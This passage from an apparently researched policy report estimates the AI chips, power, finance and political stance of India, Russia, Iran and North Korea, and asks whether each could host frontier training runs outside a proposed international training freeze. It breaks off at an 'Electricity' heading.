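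The Mission's budget is also small by frontier standards. Suppliers bid as low as ₹140 an hour to provide an H100. At that price, the GPT-6 Astra run would cost about ₹9,700 crore, or 94% of the Mission's budget.

India's public supercomputers would add very little. The 40 machines in the national supercomputing programme have a combined speed of 68 petaflops, according to Prokerala's *India's supercomputing capabilities expanding to support AI, weather forecasting, scientific research* (2026). If that is measured in 64-bit arithmetic, as is usual for supercomputers, about 1,000 H100s could match it. The IndiaAI Mission has also ordered a 1.1-exaflop system, which would equal about 1,100 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic.

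### Who will own the large sites

The table converts power to H100-equivalents at Colossus 2's ratio and counts each of Yotta's GPUs as a Blackwell. The last column assumes 40% utilisation and a single cluster.

| Project | Chip owner | Size | H100-equivalents | Status | GPT-6 Astra run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance, first stage | Reliance | 44 MW | 52,000 | Under construction, due February to April 2027 | 560 days |
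| Reliance, next stage | Reliance | 120 MW | 141,000 | Announced | 205 days |
| Yotta, Delhi | Yotta | 95,000 GPUs | 238,000 | Announced | 122 days |
| Reliance for Meta, Jamnagar | Probably Meta | 168 MW | 197,000 | Agreed, due mid-2028 | 147 days |
| Google, Visakhapatnam | Google | 1 GW | 1,170,000 | Under construction, first phase due 2028 | 25 days |

American companies would own about three-quarters of this computing power. None of it was known to be running in early December 2026.

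Reliance, India's largest company, is building a data centre at Jamnagar in Gujarat. At its annual meeting in June, it promised to have the first 120 MW ready by the end of 2026. It said that its first Nvidia GB300 chips there would equal more than 75,000 H100s, and that the full 120 MW could hold the equivalent of more than 200,000 (Reliance Industries' *Transcript- RIL AGM* (2026)). Those figures compare how fast the chips run finished models, so the table's estimate, which is about 30% lower, is a better guide to training.

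The schedule appears to have slipped since then. On 30 October, Reliance's chief financial officer told analysts that 44 MW would be ready in four to six months, and that "another 120-megawatt" would take some time (Reliance Industries' *Webcast & Transcript* (2026)). The company did not say where the 44 MW would be, but it is probably the start of the Jamnagar project, because the initial GB300 chips would need about that much power.

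Reliance is also building a 168 MW data centre at Jamnagar from which Meta will lease capacity. Reliance will manage the building, electricity and network, according to The Pioneer's *RIL, Meta partner to develop 168 MW AI enabled data centre* (2026). On the October call, Reliance said that it was building a site for a large cloud company, presumably this site, and that the customer would pay for the GPUs. If India seized the site, it would already have a local operator who knew the building.

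Google's site in Visakhapatnam, on the east coast, is much larger. Google broke ground in April 2026 and hopes to finish every phase within five years, according to a Business Standard interview summarised in *Google、ヴィシャーカーパトナムに1GWのAIハブ* (Deshmukh, 2026). The state's chief minister has announced that the site will open on 15 August 2028, India's Independence Day (Aruna, 2026, *Google Data Centre To Be Inaugurated On August 15, 2028*). *Power, water, jobs* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that some residents oppose the project because they fear it will harm the environment.

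Google may take much longer to fill the site with chips. It plans to invest $15 billion across three campuses (Dhruvaraj, 2026, *Google’s $15 billion Vizag AI hub to support local AI services*). At Colossus 2's costs, that would pay for about 400 MW, including chips, and Google also has to pay for undersea cables. Many of the chips would probably be Google's own, and Indian engineers would find those harder to use after a seizure than Nvidia's.

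Yotta's plan would give India its largest domestically owned cluster, but the evidence for it is thin. *Yotta’s $7.5B GPU Bet Reshapes India’s AI Race*, an article on the trade website Compute Forecast, reports that the company wants to install 95,000 Nvidia GPUs in Delhi. The $7.5 billion cost is about right for that many Blackwells. Other promises are further off. The Adani group has pledged $100 billion for data centres by 2035, and Tata Consultancy Services has agreed to provide OpenAI with 100 MW of capacity, which could grow to a gigawatt.

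### What India has trained

By February 2026, the government had chosen 12 teams to build models. They include the start-up Sarvam AI and BharatGen, a group led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, according to the Press Information Bureau. By August, the government had selected 20 proposals, eight of them for small language models.

Sarvam 105B, released in early 2026, is one of the largest models trained from scratch in India. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights, the active ones, to process each token. The estimates below therefore use the same formula as for the Emirati models but count only the active weights:

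| Model | Total weights | Active weights | Tokens | Estimated FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam 30B | 30 billion | 2.4 billion | 16 trillion | 2.3 × 10²³ |
| Sarvam 105B | 105 billion | 10.3 billion | 12 trillion | 7.4 × 10²³ |
| K2-V2 (Abu Dhabi) | 70 billion | 70 billion | 12 trillion | 5 × 10²⁴ |

GPT-6 Astra took about 1,350 times as much computation to train as Sarvam 105B, and even GPT-4 took 27 times as much. Sarvam 105B would fall below the 10²⁴ FLOP threshold for the MIRI draft's ban, but Sarvam would have needed inspectors' approval to train it.

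Sarvam could apparently have trained a larger model. In 2025, the government allotted it 4,096 H100s for six months. At 40% utilisation, these could perform 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than GPT-4's training took, but the final runs for Sarvam's two models together used about 4% of that. Experiments and post-training would have taken some of the rest, and Sarvam may not have had all the chips for the whole period. Still, the final run for Sarvam 105B would have taken only about five days on all 4,096 chips, so chips were probably not the only limit.

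BharatGen's Param2 model is smaller, with 17 billion weights, but the group has government funding to work towards a trillion. The Chinese model Kimi K2 has a trillion weights, of which 32 billion are active, and its developer trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. Training a similar BharatGen model would take about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the same as DeepSeek-V3. This would be a large advance for India but only 0.3% of the computation used to train GPT-6 Astra.

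These projects give Indian engineers experience with clusters of a few thousand chips. To go much further, India would probably have to bring home some of the many Indians who work at American AI companies.

### Building time, money and imports

India has more than 500 GW of generating capacity, so it could easily produce the 246 MW needed to repeat the GPT-6 Astra run in 100 days, but getting the electricity to a new site is harder. A typical power line between Indian states takes 30 to 36 months to build, and disputes over land often add years, according to research cited by Phillips-Robins and colleagues. These delays are the main reason India ranks only fifth in their model despite its cheap labour and construction.

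Reliance can avoid some of these delays because it owns an industrial site and is building its own solar farm in Kutch, also in Gujarat. It has said solar power from Kutch will supply all of the Jamnagar data centre's electricity. But on Reliance Industries' October call, an executive would not confirm that workers had installed the first panel, and expected the first grid connection in early 2027. The data centre may therefore have to start on other power.

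Cost would be a bigger obstacle for a start-up than for Reliance Industries or the central government. A cluster like the one used for GPT-6 Astra would cost about $8 billion. Reliance could afford that, having spent $15.2 billion on capital projects and made a net profit of $10.1 billion in the year to March 2026, but its investors would want to know who would pay to use the cluster. For the central government, the cost would be about 1.5% of one year's budget, which is large but not impossible for a single project.

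For now, India can also buy chips more easily than Saudi Arabia or Malaysia. The United States put India in group A:5 of its export rules in 2018, eight years before it added the Emirates. The November 2026 rule added a licence requirement for five countries, but not for India. The Indian government is trying to find customers for the chips its suppliers already have, and shows no sign of stockpiling chips ahead of a freeze.

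### Chips made in India

The Indian government acknowledges its dependence on imported GPUs, which, according to its Digital India website, "are primarily manufactured in one country". Tom's Hardware's *India targets creating homegrown GPUs within 2 years* reports that India aims to develop its own within two years. India also plans to sell two domestic processor designs, SHAKTI and VEGA, but these are general-purpose processors, not AI chips.

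Designing its own AI chips would not give India a supply of them, because it would still need a foundry in a country unlikely to join the agreement. The government has approved ten semiconductor plants, but most will package or test chips or make simpler components. The most relevant is Tata's factory in Gujarat, which is designed to make 28-nanometre and older circuits. Nvidia moved its best chips past the 28-nanometre class about a decade ago.

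Google's first AI chip, made with 28-nanometre technology, shows roughly what a 28-nanometre factory could produce. It performed 92 trillion 8-bit operations a second, while an H100 performs nearly 2,000 trillion. Matching 250,000 H100s on paper would take over five million of the older chips, which Google designed only to run finished models. A training chip would also need fast memory, which India does not make. *Google takes Vizag AI hub beyond digital infrastructure* (The New Indian Express, 2026) describes Google's plan to assemble AI hardware in Andhra Pradesh. This would build useful skills but still depend on imported chips.

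India's own programme therefore seems very unlikely to supply a frontier cluster before the late 2030s. It could help sooner with spare parts, servers and simpler components, which would make imported chips last longer.

### The nuclear precedent

The NPT lets the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep their weapons and requires all other members to forgo them. India has objected to this division since the treaty opened for signature in 1968. Its foreign minister called the NPT a "flawed treaty" in 2007 and said that India's refusal to sign did not reflect a lack of commitment to non-proliferation.

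Staying outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) at first limited India's access to foreign nuclear technology and fuel. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the main exporters of nuclear technology formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and tightened their controls. India built its own reactors, but by 2008 they were running at around half their capacity for lack of uranium. That year, at the urging of the United States, the group granted India a waiver that let it buy reactors and fuel without joining the NPT. In return, India put its civilian reactors under international safeguards and repeated its promise not to test, but it kept its military programme exempt from inspection.

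An Indian government might hope for a similar deal on AI, in which it opened its commercial data centres to inspectors, kept a state laboratory closed and went on buying chips. The parties might be tempted to accept under Belfield's scheme, since they would still be training AI themselves. If the agreement were a freeze, however, the closed laboratory would be the haven it was meant to prevent.

India would also have less bargaining power than it had over nuclear trade. During the 34 years it waited for the Nuclear Suppliers Group's waiver, it had some uranium and could build reactors, but it cannot make advanced AI chips, and any it already owned would be obsolete within a few years. The United States pushed for the waiver partly because it wanted India as a partner against China. China accepted the waiver reluctantly and has since opposed India's membership of the group. If the United States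 and China led an AI agreement together, China could block an exception for India.

India has joined some arms-control treaties and rejected others. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and destroyed its stockpile. That treaty bans chemical weapons for all members and subjects them to the same inspections. In 1996 India rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. This treaty also applies the same rule to every member, but India objected that countries with large arsenals could keep and improve them without further tests.

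The MIRI draft has features of both treaties. It would ban new frontier training everywhere, including in the United States and China. But those two countries would start with the best existing models and most of the chips, and each could block any decision of the Executive Council. India could reasonably say that the leaders were stopping the race while they were ahead. It would probably also resist the rule that American and Chinese inspectors must approve medium-sized runs on site, because Indian and Chinese soldiers died on the two countries' disputed border in 2020.

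### What India says about AI agreements

Indian officials usually discuss AI governance in terms of access. Prime Minister Narendra Modi told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that "governance is also about ensuring access to all, especially in the Global South". In November that year, the government's AI guidelines stated that, other things being equal, "responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint".

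India hosted the next AI summit in February 2026, where Modi listed national sovereignty among five principles for AI. During the summit, the government announced 20,000 more GPUs and described India as "positioning itself firmly among the world’s leading AI powers" (Press Information Bureau). Nearly ninety countries and organisations, including the United States and China, supported the summit's declaration, but it is voluntary and sets no limits on training.

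These statements suggest that India would be a difficult partner for a freeze, but they do not commit it to staying out. None of them covers the case where the United States and China had both stopped training and were asking everyone else to do the same. India wants access to AI, which it could keep by using existing models in monitored data centres. An agreement that guaranteed India chips for this purpose and gave it a seat on the council would address much of its objection.

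### Reasons to join

American companies and the US government already give India good reasons to cooperate. Besides Google's $15 billion, Microsoft has promised to invest $17.5 billion and Amazon $35 billion, though not all of that is for AI. In February 2026, India and the United States agreed to expand trade in GPUs and other data-centre equipment as part of a framework for a trade deal. India also joined Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on supply chains for chips and AI. None of these arrangements obliges India to limit training, but India could lose much of their benefit if it became a haven.

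India also earns more than $200 billion a year from exporting software and related services, and the United States is the largest customer. Sanctions on that trade would cost India far more each year than a frontier cluster would. Companies such as Reliance and Tata, which would have to build a haven, also depend on American partners and customers, so they might oppose it.

The threat of force would be much weaker against India than against the Emirates, because bombing data centres in a nuclear-armed country could start a war far more dangerous than most governments would accept. Cyber-sabotage would carry less risk, but the parties would still have to rely mainly on trade, persuasion and control of the chip supply. They would need to deny India new chips before it had a large cluster.

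If a freeze began in early 2027, Reliance's 52,000 H100-equivalents could repeat the Grok 4 run in about nine months, or longer if its engineers needed many experiments. If it began in 2029, and Reliance and Yotta had carried out their plans, each could have a cluster able to repeat the GPT-6 Astra run in seven months or less. India would then no longer need to seize anything from an American company.

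## Russia

Like India, Russia has nuclear weapons, which would make the parties to an agreement reluctant to bomb its data centres. It is already under heavy sanctions for invading Ukraine, so the parties would have few new penalties to threaten. It has plenty of electricity and a long tradition of training mathematicians and programmers. But Russian owners together probably have fewer than 50,000 H100-equivalents, and they are finding it harder to buy more. In October 2026, Ukrainian drones hit the data centres that house Russia's three largest publicly disclosed supercomputers.

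### How many chips Russia has

Yandex, Russia's leading internet search company, owns all three supercomputers. Yandex's *Supercomputers* lists 1,592 Nvidia A100 chips in the biggest, Chervonenkis. The A100 is the H100's predecessor and about a third as fast. EWDN's *Yandex supercomputers top entries from Russia and Eastern Europe* gives the speeds of the other two, which suggest that the three together have about 3,700 A100s, or 1,200 H100-equivalents. They were the fastest Russian machines on the public world ranking at the time, so any other Russian machine on it could add at most about 300 H100-equivalents. Chervonenkis ranked 19th in the world in November 2021 and 79th by June 2025. By then, Nebius, the Dutch company run by Yandex's co-founder, had a system more than ten times as powerful, according to The Moscow Times (2025).

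Most of Russia's AI chips probably arrived through other countries after the invasion of Ukraine. In one case, an Indian drug company exported 1,111 Dell AI servers, worth $300 million, to Russia between April and August 2024, according to a Bloomberg investigation partly reprinted by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. Specifications for 998 of the servers listed H100 GPUs. This server model holds eight GPUs, so the 1,111 servers probably contained nearly 9,000.

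Two other estimates are of similar size. An insider quoted in *As DeepSeek Rises, Russia Falls Behind On AI* (Dobrynin, 2025) said that Sber, the state-controlled bank that leads Russian AI development, had gathered about 9,000 GPUs since February 2022, but Dobrynin could not confirm the number. Some of these GPUs may be the chips from India. In March 2025, a vice president of the telecoms company Rostelecom estimated that Russian data centres had about 10,000 GPUs and would need 70,000 by 2030 (*AI Market in Russia Lacks Video Cards*, www1.ru, 2025).

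Russians spent 62.7 billion roubles (about $800 million) on AI accelerators in 2025, up roughly 20% from 2024, according to an analysts' estimate in Tom's Hardware's *While the U.S. flip-flops on chip sanctions*. At the price per chip of the Indian shipment, the combined spending of both years would have bought 44,000 H100s. That is a rough ceiling, and the real number must be well below it because the most popular model was the RTX 4060, a video gaming card.

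Russia's total is therefore probably between 10,000 and 50,000 H100-equivalents, and more likely in the lower half of that range. These are the times for a final run at 40% utilisation:

| Russian stock, in H100-equivalents | 10²⁶ FLOP | Grok 4 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 290 days | 4 years | 8 years |
| 20,000 | 145 days | 2 years | 4 years |
| 50,000 | 58 days | 290 days | 19 months |

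Even these times are optimistic, since they assume the government could take every chip from its owner and connect them all in one place. If all of Sber's 9,000 GPUs were H100s, the bank would need about 320 days for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and it could not use those chips to serve customers in the meantime.

The state could own more chips than anyone outside knows. T-invariant (2024), a Russian science news site, reported that Moscow State University's new AI supercomputer was absent from the world ranking although it was fast enough to qualify. The Insider's *Covering their trail* found that Russian customs data for 2025 omit 180 categories of high-tech goods that earlier data included. But a secret cluster like the one used to train GPT-6 Astra would have to be at least five times as large as the highest estimate for the whole country. It would also need more than 200 MW of power, so foreign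 intelligence services would probably have noticed it.

The total is tiny by world standards. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of the AI chips it helps make for Google in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, it ships 50,000 in just over two days.

Even with 10,000 H100-equivalents, however, Russia could pass the MIRI draft's ban threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in three days. If 10²⁶ FLOP were enough to train a dangerous model, Russia could eventually train one with the chips it already has.

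### Replacing and protecting the chips

One company, Kodik, estimates that the number of GPU servers reaching Russia without the manufacturer's consent fell from thousands in 2024 to dozens in 2026, and that delivery now takes six months instead of two (CNews, *Российский бизнес ищет новые каналы поставок GPU-серверов*, 2026). Dozens of servers would contain a few hundred chips. If 9% of chips developed a fault each year, as in Meta's Llama 3 cluster, a stock of 20,000 would have 1,800 faults a year, and Nvidia does not honour the warranty on chips that reach Russia this way.

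Ukraine's foreign intelligence service asserts in UNN's *Collapse is imminent* that worn-out equipment has brought 20% of Russia's commercial data centres close to failure. Ukraine has an interest in that conclusion, and the small commercial sites it describes would matter little to a frontier training run.

Drones hit Yandex's site at Sasovo on the night of 7 October, its largest data centre at Kaluga the next night and a third site at Vladimir on the night of 10 October. All three supercomputers went out of service, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026). The sites cool their servers with outside air, so smoke could have carried soot onto the circuit boards, where it causes short circuits. Four specialists thought the damage was serious, but they inferred this from the cooling system's design and had not inspected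 the machines. Cleaning the equipment could take months, and replacing ruined chips could take years.

The sites Ukraine struck in October, some of which belonged to Sber, held about 11% of Russia's data-centre capacity, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). Most services were running again by November, though full repairs could take six months.

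A training run is more vulnerable to such attacks than an ordinary cloud service, which can move to another building. A host with only one large cluster would have to stop training until it repaired the site. Russia could build further east, but distance is only a partial defence. In June 2025, Ukraine attacked an air base in the Irkutsk region of Siberia with drones it had smuggled close to the target in trucks.

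President Vladimir Putin has since signed a decree that lets companies use data centres abroad if the security services agree. Kazakhstan is the obvious choice, as many Russian companies already operate freely there. AsiaOne's *Kazakhstan boosts AI co-operation with Russia* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a $2 billion AI centre that the Kazakh bank Freedom Holding plans to build. The bank's first order is for up to 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. At eight chips a server, that is about 6,000 H100-equivalents. At Colossus 2's costs, $2 billion would pay for about 60,000 H100-equivalents.

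Russian developers probably couldn't use much of that computing capacity openly. The US rule of November 2026 on remote use of AI chips applies to Russian companies as well as Chinese ones, because Russia is also under a US arms embargo. Freedom Holding's Russian-born founder gave up his Russian citizenship in 2022 and cut business ties with the country, and he would have a lot to lose by helping Sber.

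### What Russia has trained

The strongest known model developed in Russia is probably GigaChat 4, which Sber presented in late November 2026. Anyone may download and modify it. Vedomosti's *«Сбер» представит крупнейшую российскую языковую модель в конце ноября* (2026) calls Sber's new model the largest in Russia and cites experts' estimates that it cost 4 billion to 6 billion roubles ($52 million to $78 million) to develop. If Sber had spent all of that on computing at the Carnegie model's price of $10 an hour per GB200, it could have bought 2 to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about as much as OpenAI used to train GPT-4 in 2022 and at most 3% of what was used to train GPT-6 Astra. Sber's actual chip and staff costs may be quite different, so this estimate is only a guide to scale.

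Sber appears to train its models from scratch. *GigaChat Family* (Mamedov, Kosarev et al., 2025), which describes earlier GigaChat models, lists five people who prepared data for pretraining and three who ran it. Other teams at Sber provided the infrastructure. ITWeb's *GigaChat 4, Kandinsky 6.5 and other AI initiatives* (2026), which carries Sber's announcement, describes the new model's architecture as the company's own. In 2025 Yandex trained the small YandexGPT 5 Lite from scratch but started the larger Pro version from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5.

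On Sber's own tests, GigaChat 4 tied with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on general tasks, at 87 points each, and beat Qwen 3.5 in Russian conversation, 86 to 82. Sber compared it with four Chinese models and one from the French company Mistral, but no American ones. Even if Sber's scores are accurate, GigaChat 4 is probably at least several months behind the leaders, because Chinese models trail American ones by that much.

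Many Russian businesses prefer Chinese models. On Yandex's own platform for business customers, Yandex's models processed only 54% of the tokens in the first half of 2026, while Qwen processed 21.2% and DeepSeek 13.5%. Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026) attributes the growth of Chinese models to price and easier payment. According to Charter 97's *Санкции оставили Россию без передовых чипов для развития ИИ* (2026), the state oil company Rosneft has said that requiring AI models to be developed only by Russian companies and trained on Russian data is technically unfeasible.

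A Russian haven might therefore do best to start with a Chinese open model and train it further, which takes far less computation than training a model from scratch. With 10,000 H100-equivalents, the haven would exceed the MIRI draft's limit on post-training in about seven hours.

A shortage of engineers doesn't seem to be the main constraint at this scale. Sber can evidently train a competent model with the people it has, though many of Russia's specialists have emigrated. Few of those who remain could have run a cluster of 100,000 chips, because Russia has never had one.

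### Chips made in Russia

Russia can't make advanced AI chips. Its largest chip factory, Mikron, near Moscow, mass-produces circuits of 90 nanometres and larger, a generation that the leading manufacturers reached in the early 2000s. It processes a few thousand wafers a month, while TSMC processes more than a million. Russian companies could design a modern processor and have TSMC make it until Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, when TSMC stopped supplying them.

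The government's 2022 plan aimed for production of 28-nanometre chips by 2030. If it succeeded, Russia would match the level that Tata's factory in India is designed for, which is far too old for a frontier cluster. Russia would also need fast memory and lithography machines that it doesn't make.

The newer chip projects described by Tom's Hardware rely on China. Tramplin Electronics sells the Irtysh processor, which is based on a design from the Chinese company Loongson, but it is general-purpose and would be of little use for training. Sber bought a 41.9% stake in Element, the largest Russian chipmaker, in January 2026. Element has reportedly begun making car chips in China.

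### Electricity and money

Russia has more than 250 GW of generating capacity, so it could easily supply all its current AI chips, which need less than 100 MW. But developers have difficulty finding power where they want to build. Putin told Sber's AI conference in November that shortages of electricity, power grids and components were "becoming bottlenecks in the technological race".

Conditions for building data centres differ a lot between regions. New data centres have become impossible in the places where developers most want to build, above all Moscow, according to ComNews' *Когда столица уже не может* (2026), so companies are looking elsewhere. Southern Siberia has cheap hydroelectric power, but this attracted so many cryptocurrency miners that the government banned mining in parts of the region to prevent power shortages. Sites beside nuclear plants look better. The state nuclear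 company, Rosatom, already has a data centre next to its Kalinin plant, north-west of Moscow, and a gigawatt reactor there produces about four times the power that a cluster like GPT-6 Astra's needs.

The war makes Russia's energy supply less reliable. Ukraine has attacked Russian power stations and refineries, and *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race* (Kiselev, 2026) describes petrol shortages and energy companies that have to pay for their own air defences. According to a Vedomosti headline, the Energy Ministry wants data centres to pay for reserved power from 2027, even if they don't use it. That would discourage companies from reserving power for chips they might never get.

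Only a determined government could plausibly pay for a frontier cluster in Russia, probably at the expense of the war. A cluster of Huawei chips equivalent to 250,000 H100s would cost about $20 billion, or 1.5 trillion roubles. That is 25 times what Russia spent on AI accelerators in 2025, but only about a ninth of its 13.5 trillion rouble defence budget that year. A private company would find it much harder to finance the cluster because interest rates are high. The central bank's main rate reached 21% in late 2024 and was still 16% at the end of 2025. At 16%, the interest on $20 billion would be $3.2 billion a year, about ten times the 2025 revenue of Russia's whole AI software market, which IntelliNews' *Russia is not even a contender in the global AI race* puts at $318 million.

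### Whether Russia would join

Russian leaders have shown little interest in international limits on AI. Putin said in 2023 that it was impossible to ban AI, and has since called for Russia to have its own "sovereign" AI infrastructure and standards. Russia was one of four countries that voted against a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, and one of three that voted against another in 2024, though neither resolution would have banned anything. Russia's digital minister has signed a manifesto that calls for a person to be able to stop an AI agent, but it covers software development and does not address limits on training.

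Still, Russia has more to gain from a freeze than these statements suggest. It is far behind, and a freeze would stop the United States and China from pulling further ahead. Russia would also give up little, since its priorities don't depend on frontier models. T-invariant quotes the head of Moscow State University's AI institute as calling the country's approach "more pragmatic", with uses in drones and the oil and gas industry.

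Inspections would be the main obstacle to Russia joining. Under the MIRI draft, Russia would have to declare even its military clusters and admit American inspectors. In 2023, after inspections had already stopped, Russia suspended its participation in New START, its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States. It would probably demand major concessions for joining, such as sanctions relief, and it might stay out just to keep its military computing secret. If it stayed out, the parties would have to monitor a country with few chips and no declared plan to train a frontier model.

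### China as the deciding supplier

Russia already gets much of its restricted technology from China. The Kyiv School of Economics (KSE, 2026) finds that China plays a critical role in supplying the goods that Western governments most want to keep from Russian arms makers. Nvidia chips, which still make up about 84% of AI accelerator sales in Russia, also arrive through China, as well as Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and India.

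China has been less willing to supply its own AI chips. Sber's chief executive, German Gref, visited China in May 2026 to ask for the most advanced ones and told Russian television that Sber hoped to run GigaChat on Chinese processors. A person who knew about the talks told Reuters that they were inconclusive. Huawei has large orders to fill for Chinese customers, and as of April, Epoch AI (2026) had found no evidence of significant sales of Huawei's AI chips outside China. Allen Maggard, an analyst at C4ADS, told Tom's Hardware that Russia's civilian technology companies cannot afford to expand with Western chips, which leaves China as their cheapest option.

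If China joined a freeze, it would have to stop Huawei's sales to Russia and the resale of Nvidia chips there. Russia could try to buy from another country outside the agreement, but that country would have few chips to spare once its own supply had ended. Russia would be left with at most 50,000 ageing H100-equivalents and the Chinese open models it had already downloaded. China also buys much of Russia's oil and gas, so it could put more pressure on Moscow than the United States can.

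If China stayed out of the agreement or later withdrew, Russia could become a frontier host fairly quickly by using Chinese chips. A quarter of Huawei's 2026 output would be about 220,000 H100-equivalents, enough to repeat the GPT-6 Astra run in about 130 days. But China would have less reason to supply the chips, since it could use them at home, where it has better engineers and faces no risk of Ukrainian drone attacks.

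China might have more use for a Russian site if it had joined the agreement and wanted to cheat. Russia could offer electricity, secrecy and nuclear protection, and China could send the chips across the long land border. Inspectors ought to notice if enough chips for a run like GPT-6 Astra's were diverted from Huawei's output. But a cluster of 29,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, would take only about 3% of Huawei's 2026 output.

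## Iran and North Korea

Iran and North Korea probably each have fewer AI chips than the 4,096 that the Indian government allotted to one start-up. People who doubt that any limit on AI could hold often name the two as countries that would never accept one, and both have kept up weapons programmes through decades of sanctions. North Korea has stolen almost enough money to pay for a frontier cluster, but it would find it very hard to use that money to get one working.

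### What Iran has

There is no reliable public count of Iran's AI chips. The supercomputers it has described are tiny. Amirkabir University of Technology in Tehran unveiled one called Simorgh in 2021, and Data Center Dynamics reported that it contained black-market equipment. Its target speed was one petaflop, which about 15 H100s could match in 64-bit arithmetic. Tom's Hardware's *Iran Reveals Simorgh Supercomputer, Says Another Is Imminent* describes plans for a successor a hundred times as fast, with no firm date. Panthera, a cluster in Isfahan listed by the computing centre NHPCC, has a speed of 2.24 petaflops, which about 33 H100s could match.

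The government has since bought AI chips but has struggled to keep to its schedule. In February 2025 an official promised three "GPU farms", the first that May, according to ANA's *Iran to Launch 3 GPU Farms to Develop AI* (2025). By August the vice president for science, Hossein Afshin, was promising a farm by early October (ANA's *VP* (2025)). Iran Daily's *Iran to launch national GPU farm for AI training by late September* quotes him warning of "a slight delay due to the country's circumstances".

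Iranian officials had spoken of investing $20 billion in AI, but by December 2025 the government had set aside only $115 million, according to The National's *Smart drones and smuggled chips* (2025). US sanctions block sales of Nvidia chips to Iran, and buyers on the grey market have paid three times the world price. At three times the 2025 H100 price of about $31,000, the whole $115 million would buy about 1,200 H100s.

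At 40% utilisation, 1,200 H100s could pass the MIRI draft's ban threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in 24 days. They would need six and a half years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP and 66 years to repeat the GPT-6 Astra training run. The armed forces may have bought more chips with other budgets, but even ten times as many chips would take more than six years to repeat that run.

Iran also can't make its own advanced chips. In 2025 an Iranian company announced the first AI hardware designed and built in the country, according to the newspaper Farhikhtegan. But a design would not be enough, because Iran has no factory that can make advanced chips and no foreign foundry could openly take its orders.

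Iran has more AI researchers than its supply of chips can support. It ranks 15th in the world for AI publications in one index that The National cites, but many graduates leave because there is little work for them. Alireza Karami, an Iranian expert on industrial AI, calls the country's models "impressive but small in scale".

### What the war destroyed

Much of the national AI programme ran through Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, the top choice for Iran's science and engineering students according to The Boston Globe's *Iranians condemn strike on a top university* (2026). The government built its AI platform with Sharif. Afshin told parliament that 12 universities and nearly 20 companies had connected to such a platform (CISTC's *VP*).

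An air strike hit Sharif University of Technology's computing centre in the early hours of 6 April 2026. It destroyed servers and decades of research data, according to an open letter from the university's president (2026). The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026) reports that the data centre supported the national AI platform. A student who worked at Sharif's AI centre told Middle East Eye that most of the centre's equipment was gone and that the centre had no military connection. Iran International reports that the university has close ties to the Revolutionary Guards and is under European, British and Japanese sanctions for work on military and missile projects.

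The strike shows how vulnerable to attack an Iranian training site would be. The United States and Israel were willing to bomb a university data centre with far too little computing power to train a frontier model. They would presumably be at least as willing to bomb a site that could train one, and Iran has no nuclear weapons to deter them.

Iran's two priorities for AI, saving energy in industry and strengthening security, do not require a frontier model. Sharif University, which is working again, opened a centre in November that applies AI to industrial energy saving (Press TV, *Sharif University launches energy AI center to boost industrial efficiency*, 2026). In October, Iran's supreme leader urged greater use of AI for security (The National, *Iran's supreme leader calls for greater use of AI to strengthen security*, 2026).

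### What North Korea has

North Korea set up an AI research institute in 2013. Its scientists have published papers on subjects such as speech recognition, nuclear reactor safety and battle simulation. Kim Jong Un has made AI for military drones a priority. In 2025 a South Korean state think tank, the Institute for National Security Strategy, reported that North Korean researchers were using Nvidia gaming graphics cards. There is no public evidence of a cluster with even a thousand data-centre chips.

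North Korea's hackers are much more capable. South Korea's intelligence service has estimated their number at about 8,400, and thousands of other North Koreans work remotely as programmers for foreign companies under false names. These people can write software and break into well-defended networks. Presumably few have run a large cluster of AI chips, since the country has never had one, but they might steal some of the code and training methods that a new laboratory would otherwise have to develop itself.

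### Stolen money and the price of a site

The FBI blamed North Korea for a hack that took more than $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026 (Greig 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). That is 83% of Epoch AI's $7.6 billion cost estimate for the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE.

North Korea will receive much less than it stole. Companies froze about $3 billion within days, which left $3.3 billion. The group behind the theft usually passes stolen funds straight to Chinese money launderers for a lump sum or a percentage, according to a researcher quoted by Greig, so the government gets only part of the remainder. The weapons programmes also compete for that money. Radcliffe notes in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* that US agencies have repeatedly described stolen cryptocurrency as a major source of the programmes'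 funding.

North Korea would also pay higher prices. If computing equipment makes up three-quarters of a site's cost and North Korea paid three times the usual price for it, as Iranian buyers have for chips, the $7.6 billion site would cost $19 billion. The $3.3 billion would then buy about 44,000 H100-equivalents, which would take nearly two years to complete the GPT-6 Astra run. The cryptocurrency thefts attributed to North Korea since 2021 total more than $13 billion, which would not cover the full site.

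Smuggling in the hardware may be harder than paying for it. A 200 MW site needs around 100,000 Blackwell chips, and Nvidia's current systems pack 72 of them into a rack that weighs over a tonne. North Korea would have to bring in about 1,400 such racks unnoticed. Older chips would be easier to move, since Brookings notes that single H100s are portable enough to smuggle, but North Korea would need two and a half times as many. The site's total computing power would be more than a third of Epoch AI's median estimate for everything smuggled into China through 2025. UN sanctions have banned sales of machinery and electrical equipment to North Korea since 2017, so servers, transformers and cooling units would also have to come in illegally.

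Once in use, 100,000 chips would develop about 9,000 faults a year at the rate seen in Meta's Llama 3 cluster. North Korea could not send faulty chips back to Nvidia, so it would have to smuggle in replacements for as long as it used the site.

### Electricity

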